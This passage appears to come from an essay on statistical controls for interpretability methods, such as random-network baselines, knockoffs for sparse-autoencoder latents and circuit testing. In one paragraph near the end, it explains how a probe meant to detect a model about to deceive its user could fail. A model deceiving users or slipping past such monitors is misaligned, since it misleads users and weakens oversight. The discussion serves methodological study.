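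Using raw scores can set the threshold too high for some layers. Zhang and Bowman's random networks tagged parts of speech with about 94% accuracy from the first layer and 90% from the second. If the standard deviation among random networks is half a point, a trained second layer at 93% would be six standard deviations above the average random second layer. It would still fail the test, because nearly every random network has a first layer that scores higher. The remedy is to convert each score into a *Z*, its distance from the layer's average in standard deviations, before taking the maximum. To keep the ranking exact, the average and standard deviation should come from all *B* + 1 networks, including the trained one.

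The same approach works for units, latents, prompts and labels without anyone counting the tests, but the program must repeat the whole search on every random network. If a researcher tried four prompt wordings on the trained network and kept the best, the program must try all four on each random network and keep the best for that network. Choices that a person made after looking at the results are harder to repeat, so it helps to write them down or have a program make them.

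### Testing a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) adds hypothesis tests to criteria for circuits, such as faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues call this the closest existing version of the practice they recommend, and want to extend it to probes, latents and other kinds of explanation.

Comparing a circuit with random sets of connections in the same trained network tests whether the chosen connections matter more than others. The random sets need to be the same size as the circuit, since the result of Mahale's comparison reversed when the sizes matched. A second control, running the circuit search on random networks, tests whether the search would return an equally good circuit where there is no learned behaviour to explain.

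However, the usual measure of faithfulness, KL divergence, is unsuitable for random networks. It is zero when the circuit and the full network give the same probabilities, and grows as they differ. Suppose a trained network gives two names probabilities of 95% and 5%, and its circuit gives 90% and 10%. The divergence is about 0.017. A random network might give both names 50%, and so might almost any part of it, making the divergence 0. The random network's circuit would score better, although neither it nor the network can do the task.

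Loss recovered has a similar fault when the network has no useful output. An investigator could instead score a circuit by how often it gives the correct name, which would put the random network's circuit at about 50%. It is also sensible to check that a trained network can do a task before making a claim about how it does it.

### Knockoffs for latents

Decoy latents can also provide a fair comparison, in place of a random network. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a statistical method called knockoffs to make a decoy for every latent. The decoys have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the real latents do, but they are generated without using the labels, so they can't contain any information about the label that the latents lack.

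Enkhbayar looked for latents that indicate sentiment in Pythia-70M. Of the 32,768 latents in an SAE for one layer, he kept the 512 that were most active on average over 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He then fitted a classifier to all 512 latents and their 512 decoys at once, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. Each latent gets the statistic

*W* = size of the latent's weight − size of its decoy's weight

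A useless latent is as likely to get a negative *W* as a positive one. The number of large negative values is therefore an estimate of how many large positive values are due to chance. For any threshold *t*, the estimated share of false findings is

(1 + number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of latents with *W* ≥ *t*)

and the method uses the lowest threshold at which this share is no more than the investigator will accept. Enkhbayar accepted 10%, which gave a threshold of 0.158 and 129 latents. For 129 latents to pass, at most 11 can have had a *W* of −0.158 or less, because 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is just over 10%.

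This method tests whether a latent adds anything to the others, which a correction applied to each latent separately does not do. If two latents are both active on "terrible", each may correlate strongly with negative reviews, but one may be redundant.

The method limits false positives among the selected latents, but not how many informative latents it misses. The 383 it didn't select may include many that carry information about sentiment, so the results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 25% of the latents examined carry such information and 75% don't. He also calls latents with a strongly negative *W* misleading, but the method relies on useless latents getting such values by chance.

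The guarantee also depends on the decoys being statistically interchangeable with the latents. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a bell curve with the same averages and correlations as the latents, but SAE latents don't follow a bell curve because they are zero most of the time. One of his ten strongest latents was active on only 5% of the inputs. A decoy whose values vary continuously is a poor match for such a latent, so the real share of false findings could differ from 10%.

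### Would a random network's latents pass?

Even with perfect decoys, the method would select latents from a random network. It tests whether a latent carries information about the label beyond what the other latents carry. In a random transformer, many latents each activate on a single word. A latent that activates on "bad" helps predict that a review is negative, and its decoy doesn't, so the method should select it. By the method's own standard, this would be a correct finding.

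The false discovery rate covers false links between a latent and the label, but not false claims about where the information came from. For a random network, it may be true that a latent predicts sentiment but false that Pythia has learned to represent sentiment with it. Correcting for the number of tests has the same limit.

The number of latents that would pass is less certain. Enkhbayar's filter keeps the most active latents, and in a random transformer those may respond mostly to words such as "the" that reveal little about a review. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several random versions of the same Pythia model, so someone could settle this by running the knockoff method on those and on the trained version. If it selected 129 latents from the trained model and 120 from a typical random one, the number of latents would not be evidence of learning.

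The methods can also work together. Knockoffs would choose the latents within each network, and the Monte Carlo test would compare the networks, using as its score how well the chosen latents classify new reviews. (Enkhbayar reports an accuracy of 77.4%, but on the sentences he used for fitting.)

### What the controls cost

Méloux and colleagues argue that good controls can require little computation, even for large models. Random weights need no training, and shuffling labels or rotating activations takes at most one more run of the network. Researchers can resample stored activations to measure how much a result varies with the choice of inputs.

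That is right for probes, which are quick to refit, but less so if every random network needs its own SAE. Going by the times Heap and colleagues reported, SAEs for twenty random networks would take about 20 hours on one GPU for the 160-million-parameter Pythia and about 1,400 hours for the largest.

Investigators can save much of this time when a finding is weak. If they plan to test 20 random networks and want *p* to be at most 0.05, they can stop at the first one that matches the trained network, because *p* can then no longer fall below 2/21 (about 0.095). Even a single random network is much better than none. It can't give a *p* below 0.5, but it shows whether the score to beat is 50% or 75%.

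### Exploration and confirmation

Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. This seems reasonable, because someone reading through a thousand latents for ideas would gain little from a *p*-value for each, and a strict threshold might hide the most interesting one.

The exemption becomes a problem when a paper presents the result of exploration as a finding. A researcher can avoid this by splitting the data at the start and exploring freely on one half. The researcher then writes down a single claim, such as "latent 512 is active on sarcasm", together with the score and threshold, and tests it once on the other half. This counts as one test, regardless of how many ideas the researcher tried during exploration.

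Testing on new data reveals chance matches but not inherited structure, so it can't replace comparison with a random network. Beating random networks on one set of reviews also doesn't show that the result holds for other text. A claim that a network has learned something general needs both tests.

### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting harmful text or changing a model's behaviour. On this view, it matters little whether the method also produces explanations for a random network. Méloux and colleagues share the practical aim but reply that, without a null model, a test of usefulness can produce dead-salmon artifacts too.

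If the baseline were 0, a random SAE and an edit that changes nothing would both seem useful. The random SAE scored about 0.74 on the probing test in Chanin's audit, and the edit scores about 0.5 on the causal editing test.

Still, a random network may not be the right baseline for judging whether a probe is useful. Suppose a company wants to filter abusive messages, and a probe on its language model catches 90% of them. If a probe on a random network also catches 90%, the company didn't need the language model, but the filter still works. A keyword list would be a better comparison, because the company would otherwise use one.

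The random network matters again when the task concerns the model itself. A probe meant to detect when a model is about to deceive its user may have learned to recognise conversations in which deception is common. A random network could support such a probe, since it receives the same conversation as input. The probe would fail when two conversations look alike and the model deceives in only one, which is the case it was built for. Usefulness is a good test if the task includes such cases, but they are hard to collect.

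### Which remedy for which failure

None of these remedies covers all four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for the number of tests, or knockoffs | Estimation error from searching | The information may come from the input |
| New data | Estimation error from a small or reused sample | The same |
| Shuffled labels | Estimation error from a method that can fit anything | The same |
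| Random networks | Mismatch, if the claim is that training produced the finding | The network may not use what it learned |
| Interventions | Mismatch, if the claim is that the network uses the finding; sometimes non-identifiability | A flexible method may build the mechanism itself |
| Reporting the error that remains | Misspecification | Other explanations may fit equally well |

Researchers can assess misspecification without a control by accurately reporting how well the explanation fits. A probe that accounts for 45% of the variation in the coordinates of cities leaves 55% unexplained, even if it outperforms probes trained on a hundred random networks.

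Comparing against random networks helps little with non-identifiability. For the network with two sufficient pathways, *A* and *B*, the explanations "*A* does it" and "*B* does it" both fit perfectly, and both would beat the fits found in most random networks, with the same *p*-value. For probes, SAEs and saliency maps, where many explanations fit the same observations, Méloux and colleagues suggest allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance only linear ones. For circuits, where several pathways can each produce the behaviour, they suggest testing the network with further interventions. If several explanations remain after that, they want researchers to report all of them, which for this network means writing that either pathway is enough.
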